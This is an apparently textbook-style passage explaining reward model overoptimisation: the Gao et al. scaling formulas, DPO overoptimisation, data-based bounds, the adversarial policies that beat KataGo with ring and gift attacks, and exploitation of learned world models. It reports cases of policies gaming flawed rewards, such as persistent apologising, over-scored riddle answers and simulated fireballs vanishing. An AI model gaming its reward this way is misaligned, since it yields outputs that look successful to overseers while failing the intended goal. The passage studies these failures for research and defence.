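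### The rise and fall of the gold score

As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Overoptimisation is the stage at which more optimisation raises the score and lowers the true value. Gao and colleagues found a short formula for the gold score under each method of search. Both formulas use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

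$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

*R* is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores 0. The constants α and β differ between methods and between reward models. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves like a distance.

The α term describes a straight-line rise in the gold score as *d* increases. The best score among *n* normally distributed candidates grows roughly with the square root of ln *n*, which is nearly proportional to *d* when *n* is large. Without the β term, the gold score would keep rising like this, as the winner's value did in the earlier example before the over-scored states appeared. The β term bends the curve downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the answers away from the proxy's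 training data.

The best-of-n curve, *αd* − *βd*², has a slope of α − 2*βd*. The slope is zero at the peak, so

$$d_{peak} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{peak} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, which a chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. The score returns to zero at *d* = α/β, twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence.

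The earlier formula for the KL divergence of best-of-*n* converts these distances into numbers of candidates. It gives a *d* of 2.43 for *n* = 1,000 and 3.16 for *n* = 60,000, so drawing sixty times as many candidates moves the policy only 30% further. The table shows a curve with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
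| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

This curve peaks near *n* = 1,400. A developer who used 60,000 candidates would do more than forty times as much work for a slightly worse result. The whole gain would disappear only at about 200 billion candidates.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, because a researcher who tries enough formulas will usually find one that fits. The reinforcement learning formula passed a weaker test, in which they fitted its constants to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to a later part they had already measured. This formula must also be wrong near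 the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. The score looks roughly linear in *d*, but straight-line fits extrapolated poorly. This is inconvenient for developers, who have no gold model and can see only the proxy's score.

### What changes the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes, and β fell as the reward model grew. They interpret the decline in β as improved robustness.

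A small reduction in β can move the reinforcement learning peak a long way. The slope of that curve is α − β − β ln *d*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals *βd*. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence (*d*²) of about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. Reducing β to 0.33 moves the peak to about 58 nats and raises the gold score there to 2.5. These values are also invented, but they illustrate why a developer can't assume that a KL divergence that is safe for one reward model is safe for another.

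More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With more, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Random guessing gives a test loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The extra passes left the gold score after optimisation unchanged, while the extra data raised it substantially.

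Gao and colleagues also asked whether two reward models with the same test error resist optimisation equally well, however that error was reached. Gold scores at *n* = 1,000 gave weak evidence that they do. The worst-case results on regret show that a low test error cannot guarantee resistance to optimisation, but in these experiments it gave some indication of how well a proxy would resist.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model noticeably faster. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it is thin evidence about much larger policies.

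Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

The KL penalty, which developers commonly use to keep a policy close to its starting point, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It acted like early stopping, because training settled at a smaller divergence with the same gold score that training without a penalty reached at that point. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores and made the training run look more successful than it was. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on training settings. They mostly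 used default settings, and their algorithm already limits how far the policy can move in one update.

### Over-scored answers

Individual answers do not change as smoothly as the average curves. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose, using a proxy with 12 million parameters, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
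|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search had found the right answer by *n* = 10 and then discarded it. The tornado is an over-scored state because the proxy gives it almost four times the score of the sponge, while the gold model rates it well below the starting policy's average. This is a robustness failure, since the gold model is the label source. The gold score then rises again, which shows that a single question is a poor guide to the average.

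In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer, although a person who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge. If the intended value is what people prefer, the pothole answer would be a specification failure. The experiment cannot detect this failure because it defines the gold model's score as the truth, which makes the pothole the best answer in the table. The curves therefore measure only part of what can go wrong when human raters supply the labels, and the intended value could peak earlier than the gold score.

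The size of the measured part may also differ with human raters. The gold model and the proxies are all versions of GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that people would not make. Gao and colleagues mention such correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over. They saw similar-looking curves for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser, but do not present a full analysis.

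Reward models can over-score answers for ordinary features. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so the policy apologised persistently during reinforcement learning and the training run collapsed. They also list answer length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain short word sequences as features that policies exploit.

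An apology is often appropriate, for instance after a correction or when a system cannot help. Raters may have preferred answers with apologies in such cases, and the reward model may have generalised that preference to every answer. This is a robustness failure if the same raters would dislike an apology that serves no purpose, and a specification failure if they would approve of it anyway. The collapse fits either explanation, and only a relabelling check could decide between them.

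Huang and colleagues found a way to distinguish exploitative answers from normal ones inside a language model. For each prompt, they sorted a policy's answers by hand into eight exploitative and eight normal ones. They compared the answers' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.67 among exploitative answers, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. The researchers who sorted the answers could recognise the exploitation, which suggests that many of these answers would fail a relabelling check. However, they were looking for exploitation, and they were not the original raters.

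### The same curve without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model to exploit.

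DPO starts from a known solution. Suppose a developer wants the policy that maximises average reward minus a penalty of λ for each nat of KL divergence. For any prompt, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer *y* by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{init}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Solving for the reward gives

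$$r(y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{init}(y)} + \lambda \ln Z$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores. The developer can therefore replace the score with the logarithm of the probability ratio and train the policy directly. The policy then also serves as the reward model, and an answer's implicit reward is high if training has made that answer more likely.

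Rafailov and colleagues trained open language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. With all three methods, the proportion judged better, or win rate, rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the training data and then got worse.

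The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The fit confirms the hump but gives little reason to prefer either formula.

The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. In DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimisation in the 2022 experiments, so this result need not contradict the finding that policy size made no difference.

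The decline may have a different cause in DPO, however. In ordinary training, a search finds answers that a fixed reward model overrates, whereas in DPO the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues show this with an example of three possible answers. One comparison prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and neither includes C. If A and B start with equal probabilities, training pushes them to stay equal but does not constrain C's probability. A policy that gives 50% each to A and B therefore fits the data as well as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%.

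They also trained small networks on a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data and made those in the data less likely.

Limited models relied on simple features, and the smallest model's implicit reward tracked summary length much more closely than the larger models' rewards did. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so length was only part of the problem. A developer could not have spotted the problem from the usual training statistics, because among models of the same size, those that predicted human preferences more accurately did not write better summaries.

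These experiments don't isolate robustness failure, because people supplied the training comparisons but GPT-4 judged the results. The win rate could fall because the policies produced summaries unlike any the raters had seen, or because the summaries gained features that the raters score more highly than GPT-4 does. Having people from the original rater pool judge the summaries from late in training would help to separate these explanations.

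### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the way α and β depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They ask how much a policy can gain if the developer has *M* comparisons and allows at most *K* nats of KL divergence. They prove the bound

$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

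The gain is how much the average gold score rises above the starting policy's, and σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among possible answers. The proof treats these scores as independent draws from a normal distribution. Each possible answer has a probability *p* of being relevant to a given prompt, so a high *p* means comparisons collected for one prompt are often useful for another.

The bound combines two limits, and the tighter one applies. Best-of-n helps explain the limit from KL divergence. Among *N* normal draws, the highest is on average no more than σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean. Choosing the best of *N* answers produces a KL divergence of slightly less than ln *N* nats, so a divergence of *K* nats yields a gain of about σ√(2*K*) when *K* is large. The proof shows that no policy with a divergence of *K* nats can gain more than σ√(2*K*), whatever search method produced it.

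The number of comparisons limits how much the policy can gain. A set of *M* comparisons contains at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt on average. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even if the comparisons revealed the best of the relevant answers, the gain could not exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

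Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large budgets, one policy achieves a gain of at least about 70% of the upper bound. Under this policy, the developer picks about √(2*M*) answers and compares every pair of them.

Because of the logarithm, additional data raises the ceiling slowly. If *p* is 1, the gain can be at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times the data raises the ceiling by only 37%. Doubling the 600-comparison ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

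The advice to developers is to let the KL budget grow in proportion to ln(*pM*). A much smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a much larger one lets the policy move further than the comparisons can guide it. With 300,000 comparisons, the suggested budget is about 12.6 nats if *p* is 1 and about 8 nats if *p* is 0.01. Aouad and colleagues call *p* a stylised measure of how well data generalise between prompts, so the rule is a guide to how the budget should grow with the data rather than to its exact value.

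The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why the gold score then falls. The proof assumes a reward model that makes the best possible estimate from the data, and a larger KL budget can't reduce the average gold score of a policy that follows such estimates. A trained neural network can overrate answers unlike those in its training data, which a perfect estimator would rate as average. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured depends on such mistakes, which the theorem doesn't model.

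To test the predicted dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and larger models. The gold model, whose scores they treated as the truth, had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data contained 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, many about programming. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then searched among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the search, they used best-of-n and a second method that reweights the sampled answers with the same exponential formula as DPO, and they recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

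For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the predicted formula, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln *M*), explained 99.2% of the variation in the best-of-n peaks. A curve in √*M* explained 80.3% and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%, so some form of logarithmic growth clearly fits better. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, which is barely distinguishable from the predicted formula. With noise-free labels, √(ln *M*) had a clearer advantage over ln *M* for the two larger proxies.

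Aouad and colleagues then added random label noise, which reversed about a third of the preferences. The predicted formula still explained around 95% of the variation, although plain ln *M* did very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on the assumption of normally distributed scores, since the gold scores for four prompts they examined were all skewed towards low values.

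These fits concern the height of the peak and do not directly test the advice about where to stop. Best-of-n with 8,192 candidates reaches about 8 nats, well short of the 12.6 that the rule would suggest for the largest dataset if *p* were 1. Aouad and colleagues also did not train policies by reinforcement learning or use human labels, and they name both as next steps.

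## Go programs that misjudge positions despite deep search

The language-model experiments had to treat another model's judgement as the truth. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. Anyone can therefore check a program's estimate by finishing the game and counting the board. The best programs are far stronger than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat one of them, KataGo, in more than 97% of games, even though the opponent loses to human amateurs.

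### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy head) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value head). The value head is a reward model whose labels are game results. KataGo plays tens of millions of games against itself, and training adjusts the value head to predict each game's winner from the positions in it.

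The rules of Go define who won a finished game, which rules out a specification failure, so when the value head rates a lost position as won, the error is a robustness failure. This is slightly less certain for unfinished positions, because their labels come from KataGo's own play and could be wrong if both sides overlook a capture.

KataGo looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, called a playout, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The program adds this position and scores it with the value head, or with the actual result if the game is over. At KataGo's own turns, the playout follows the move *c* with the highest value of

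$$\bar S(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *x* is the position the playout has reached, and *N* is the number of positions in the tree from a given position onwards. $\bar S(c)$ is the average score of all the positions from *c* onwards, π(*c*) is the policy head's probability for the move to *c*, and α is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has explored little. With 10,000 positions in the tree below *x*, an untried move with a probability of 0.1% gets a bonus of 0.1α. That is ten times the bonus of a move with a probability of 50% and 5,000 positions below it. At the opponent's turns, the playout subtracts the same bonus from each move's average score and follows the move with the lowest result. When the search ends, KataGo favours the move under which it has examined the most positions.

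Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, roughly the number of playouts. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays at a superhuman level with more than 128 visits per move.

### Training an opponent to exploit the network

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller adversary network in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. In its own tree search, it predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's policy head. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game to the full program, so training began with early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, Wang and colleagues moved it to stronger versions and then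 gave KataGo more search.

An early adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass, which let it end the game while ahead on the count. A few of the adversary's stones stood inside KataGo's territory, so KataGo did not score that area under the computer rules in use. KataGo had trained on these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play. This is evidence against the explanation, suspected by some observers, that KataGo was following the human convention of agreeing to remove such stones, which would have made the failure a dispute about the specification. In a sample of 250 games, the value head put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games.

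A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this adversary completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a different one, the cyclic adversary, against the patched program, and it also beats KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

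Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network. They put the adversary on a public server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned only a novice's rank.

### The ring that the network misjudges

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The cyclic adversary gets KataGo to form a group in a closed loop, then captures it.

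Wang and colleagues describe one such game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. White opened so badly that the value head put Black's chances of winning above 90% before move 10. At move 20 White began a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which by normal judgement was already lost. Black surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined into a ring. Starting at move 74, White took more than 100 moves to enclose the ring from outside. Until White's move 189, Black could have escaped with simple moves that even someone who had played for a few months might have found. After that Black could not save the ring, and losing it lost Black the game.

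A person can usually defend against this easily. The white stones inside the ring have few liberties, so Black can capture them before White captures the ring. KataGo often didn't capture them because its value head rated the position as safe. In a typical game, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed only shortly before the capture, often only one move before it.

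The ring seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing one or two stones, without changing the best move or any group's liberties or safety. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. Wu suggested that such networks have trouble evaluating groups of this shape, which are very rare in normal play.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by people outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move without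 help from a computer.

The adversary trained only against KataGo but won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### Why deeper search helped only partly

Search improves on a value head's first estimate if the later positions are easier to judge. But the value head can give nearly the same wrong score to every position in which the doomed ring of stones is still on the board, and averaging those scores does not remove the error they share.

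Suppose the search has scored 1,000 positions before the capture at 99% each and 20 positions after it at 1% each. The average is still 97%. Once the search finds the capture, it sends more playouts there and the average falls. More search therefore helps if the capture is close enough to find.

Wang and colleagues examined ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, starting from the last position in each where it could still have won. The search ranked a winning move highest in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. The adversary in these games was an older version that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4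 for the older version. If a tree search considers five replies at each turn, looking two moves further multiplies the number of lines by 25.

In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion. The adversary's win rates may overstate how much search protects KataGo, because the adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. The adversary lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, but in five of those nine it had held a winning position at some point. When Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the winning move in all five of those games.

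In these games, the adversary finds the over-scored state and KataGo's own search then takes the program into it, whereas in best-of-n the same procedure finds the over-scored state and picks the answer. Self-play had produced almost no rings in about 57 million games, while the adversary learned to produce them reliably within about a million. Closing the ring is not always a mistake, and in one of Pelrine's games it was KataGo's best move at that point. The mistake comes later, when the search compares defending the ring with playing elsewhere. Both options look safely won, so the search has no basis for ranking the defence higher. Searching harder for moves that the value head rates highly does not correct this.

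### Defences and the adversaries that followed

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. Self-play, the original source of labels, thus provided labels for the kind of positions the adversary had found, much as in the relabelling check. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a retrained network that used search. This supports diagnosing a robustness failure, because self-play supplied useful labels once it included such positions. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again with rings.

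Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. They trained a cyclic adversary against the December 2023 network and also found a weakness that does not involve rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then tries to recapture. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, explains that a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that seemed dead survives. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds bigger rings, and it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

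They also ran nine rounds of training in which a version of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat that version. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The final network defeated all the adversaries it had trained against, but it often lost to the last adversary, which was trained to beat it, and to a new one that had never played the intermediate networks.

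The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had proposed that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained cyclic adversary beat it too. Even the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

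| Defence | New adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Adversary's training compute relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, bigger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
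| Nine rounds of training | Fresh | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is high because the transformer had received little training, and the extra training aimed at it took less compute than training the transformer itself. The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh adversary almost never won when the defended network used 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network at the same setting. The nine rounds also weakened the network in ordinary play, as the network they started from beat the final one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

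The various rings look much the same to a person, and someone who knows how to defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against them all. The networks' corrections did not carry over from one attack to another. Since changing the architecture did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program may have little occasion to explore unusual positions when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning.

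Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs less computation. It searches for situations an agent handles badly and does not train an adversary. Tseng and colleagues also cite a hybrid of convolutional network and transformer that did better than a convolutional network of similar size on known ring positions but still misjudged some. In the networks they tested themselves, training stopped the known attacks, but new ones succeeded. Their tests end with the network of May 2024 and leave out the larger ones that KataGo began to release that month.

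### When rarity protects

KataGo remains superhuman in ordinary play, where its weaknesses almost never come up and so barely affect its average performance. That is good enough for many uses. Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did.

The argument from rarity assumes that KataGo's errors do not affect which positions it meets. But an opponent who knows about the rings can try to build one in every game, so the win rate depends on how well KataGo handles rings, however rarely they appear otherwise. Finding the weakness took extensive training against a fixed copy of the network, but exploiting it afterwards was much easier. Pelrine needed only game records, and he beat some programs that the adversary had never trained against. Rarity therefore protected KataGo only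 until somebody had both a reason to look for the weakness and the means to find it. The section on remedies considers whether reward models outside games must also withstand such opponents.

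## Plans that succeed only in a learned simulation

KataGo's search uses the rules of Go, so every position in its search tree is one the moves would really produce. A robot has no such rules for what happens when its gripper pushes a cube, but it can use a world model, which is a trained predictor of how a situation changes after an action. To plan, a program proposes many action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, scores the predicted outcomes and executes the sequence with the best score. Developers can also train a policy by reinforcement learning in the world model instead of the real environment.

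The optimiser can exploit errors in both the learned reward model and the learned world model. Even a reward model that scores every real state correctly will overrate a plan if the world model predicts a better state than the plan would bring about. Researchers call this model exploitation.

### A third term in the error

Write $x$ for the state a plan really leads to and $\hat x$ for the state the world model predicts. The planner ranks plans by $S(\hat x)$, but a plan is worth $V(x)$. The difference has three parts:

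$$S(\hat x) - V(x) = \big[L(x) - V(x)\big] + \big[S(x) - L(x)\big] + \big[S(\hat x) - S(x)\big]$$

The first two terms are the specification error and the robustness error at the real outcome, and the third is the simulation error. Suppose a cube on a shelf is worth 10, a cube on the floor is worth 0, and the scoring rule gets both right. If the world model predicts that a plan will put the cube on the shelf, but the robot drops it on the floor, the first two terms are zero and the simulation error is 10.

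The relabelling check finds this error only if someone executes the plan first. Raters who saw the predicted picture of the cube on the shelf would correctly give it a 10.

A world model also learns from labels, which are recordings of what happened after past actions. Its simulation can be wrong because it was trained on accurate recordings but predicts badly for unfamiliar actions, or because it learned accurately from recordings that were wrong.

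In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated simulation error from errors in the scoring rule. They used a world model called LeWM on four simulated tasks, with 64 starting situations per task and 300 plans per situation. They scored each plan's predicted and real outcomes with the same rule, then compared both rankings with the plans' physical distance from the goal. On a task with a jointed arm, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.46 with predicted outcomes and 0.98 with real ones, so simulation error caused nearly all of the misranking. On a task of pushing an object into position, the correlation was 0.19 with predicted outcomes and 0.63 with real ones. On Cube, in which an arm moves a cube, it was near zero with both, so the scoring rule itself was uninformative on that task.

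A learned simulation with low average error can still produce plans that fail, just as a reward model with low average error can still be exploited. When Min and colleagues removed one of LeWM's training constraints, its prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but its plans succeeded less often on every task. The model had come to represent different states in nearly the same way, which made the representations easy to predict but useless for choosing between actions.

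*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. A longer search considers more plans, so the largest gap can grow.

### Fireballs that go out only in the simulation

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play Take Cover, a scenario in the shooting game Doom where the agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across the room. It scores one point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute), and an average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

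The training data came from 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network then replaced the game, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters to keep the agent alive as long as possible in this simulation.

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out. The same movements do nothing to fireballs in the real game. Survival time was still a sensible score, but it was calculated from simulated states that were false.

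Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the exploit partly to distribution shift, because the controller reached situations unlike those in the recordings. The controller also received the prediction network's internal memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could therefore learn which movements would push the network's memory into a state without fireballs.

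The remedy was to make the simulation more random. The network outputs probabilities for several possible continuations, such as a monster firing or holding still, and the simulation draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
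| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent didn't have to search for this error, and it learned nothing about dodging. At higher temperatures the fireballs moved less predictably, so tricks that relied on exact sequences of predicted states became harder to repeat. The agent trained at 1.15 did better in the real game than in the simulation because the real game was easier.

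The added randomness made the simulation less realistic, and agents sometimes died in it for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulation was too hard to learn from, and the real score fell by about a third, although it also varied much less from game to game. The simulated score was highest where the real score was lowest, so finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

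### Robots trained on generated video

Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need several rounds, in which the trained agent collects new data to improve the world model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a second such round for robot arms. Its world model generates video of what the robot's movements would do, and a separate classifier decides whether the video shows success. In one example, the generated video shows a successful grasp but the same attempt fails on the real robot, so the classifier can judge the video correctly and still reward a failure.

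Each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors grow with the length of the video. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) point out that robot world models learn mostly from human demonstrations, which usually succeed, so their predictions are often heavily biased towards success. Yin and colleagues instead let a robot play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, which produced many more slips and missed grasps to learn from.

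Jiang and colleagues started some of the generated videos close to the critical moment, so that fewer frames came before it. They also retrained the world model on 1,000 new attempts by the improved policy in each set of simulated tasks. On a real Franka arm, with three tasks and 30 attempts at each, the original policy succeeded 51% of the time and the one trained with WoVR 80%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a world model without these precautions, reached 64%, so a flawed simulation can still teach a policy something useful. But on a set of long simulated tasks, WMPO left a weak starting policy at 14%, while WoVR raised it to 36%. WoVR's video model was also more accurate, so its advantage over WMPO can't be attributed to reduced exploitation alone.

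### When a longer search makes the plan worse

A planner starts a new search for each problem, so researchers can track how the error grows within a single search. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the current plan after every iteration, using the benchmark's own simulator as a stand-in for the real world. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), draws 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to a picture of the goal. It then draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 iterations, it returns the average of the distribution as its plan.

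They call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that the planner solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. The table shows CEM's results on Cube and on two navigation tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, in which an agent has to pass through a door.

| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
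|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the best iteration | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| Success of the final plan | 39% | 64% | 77% |
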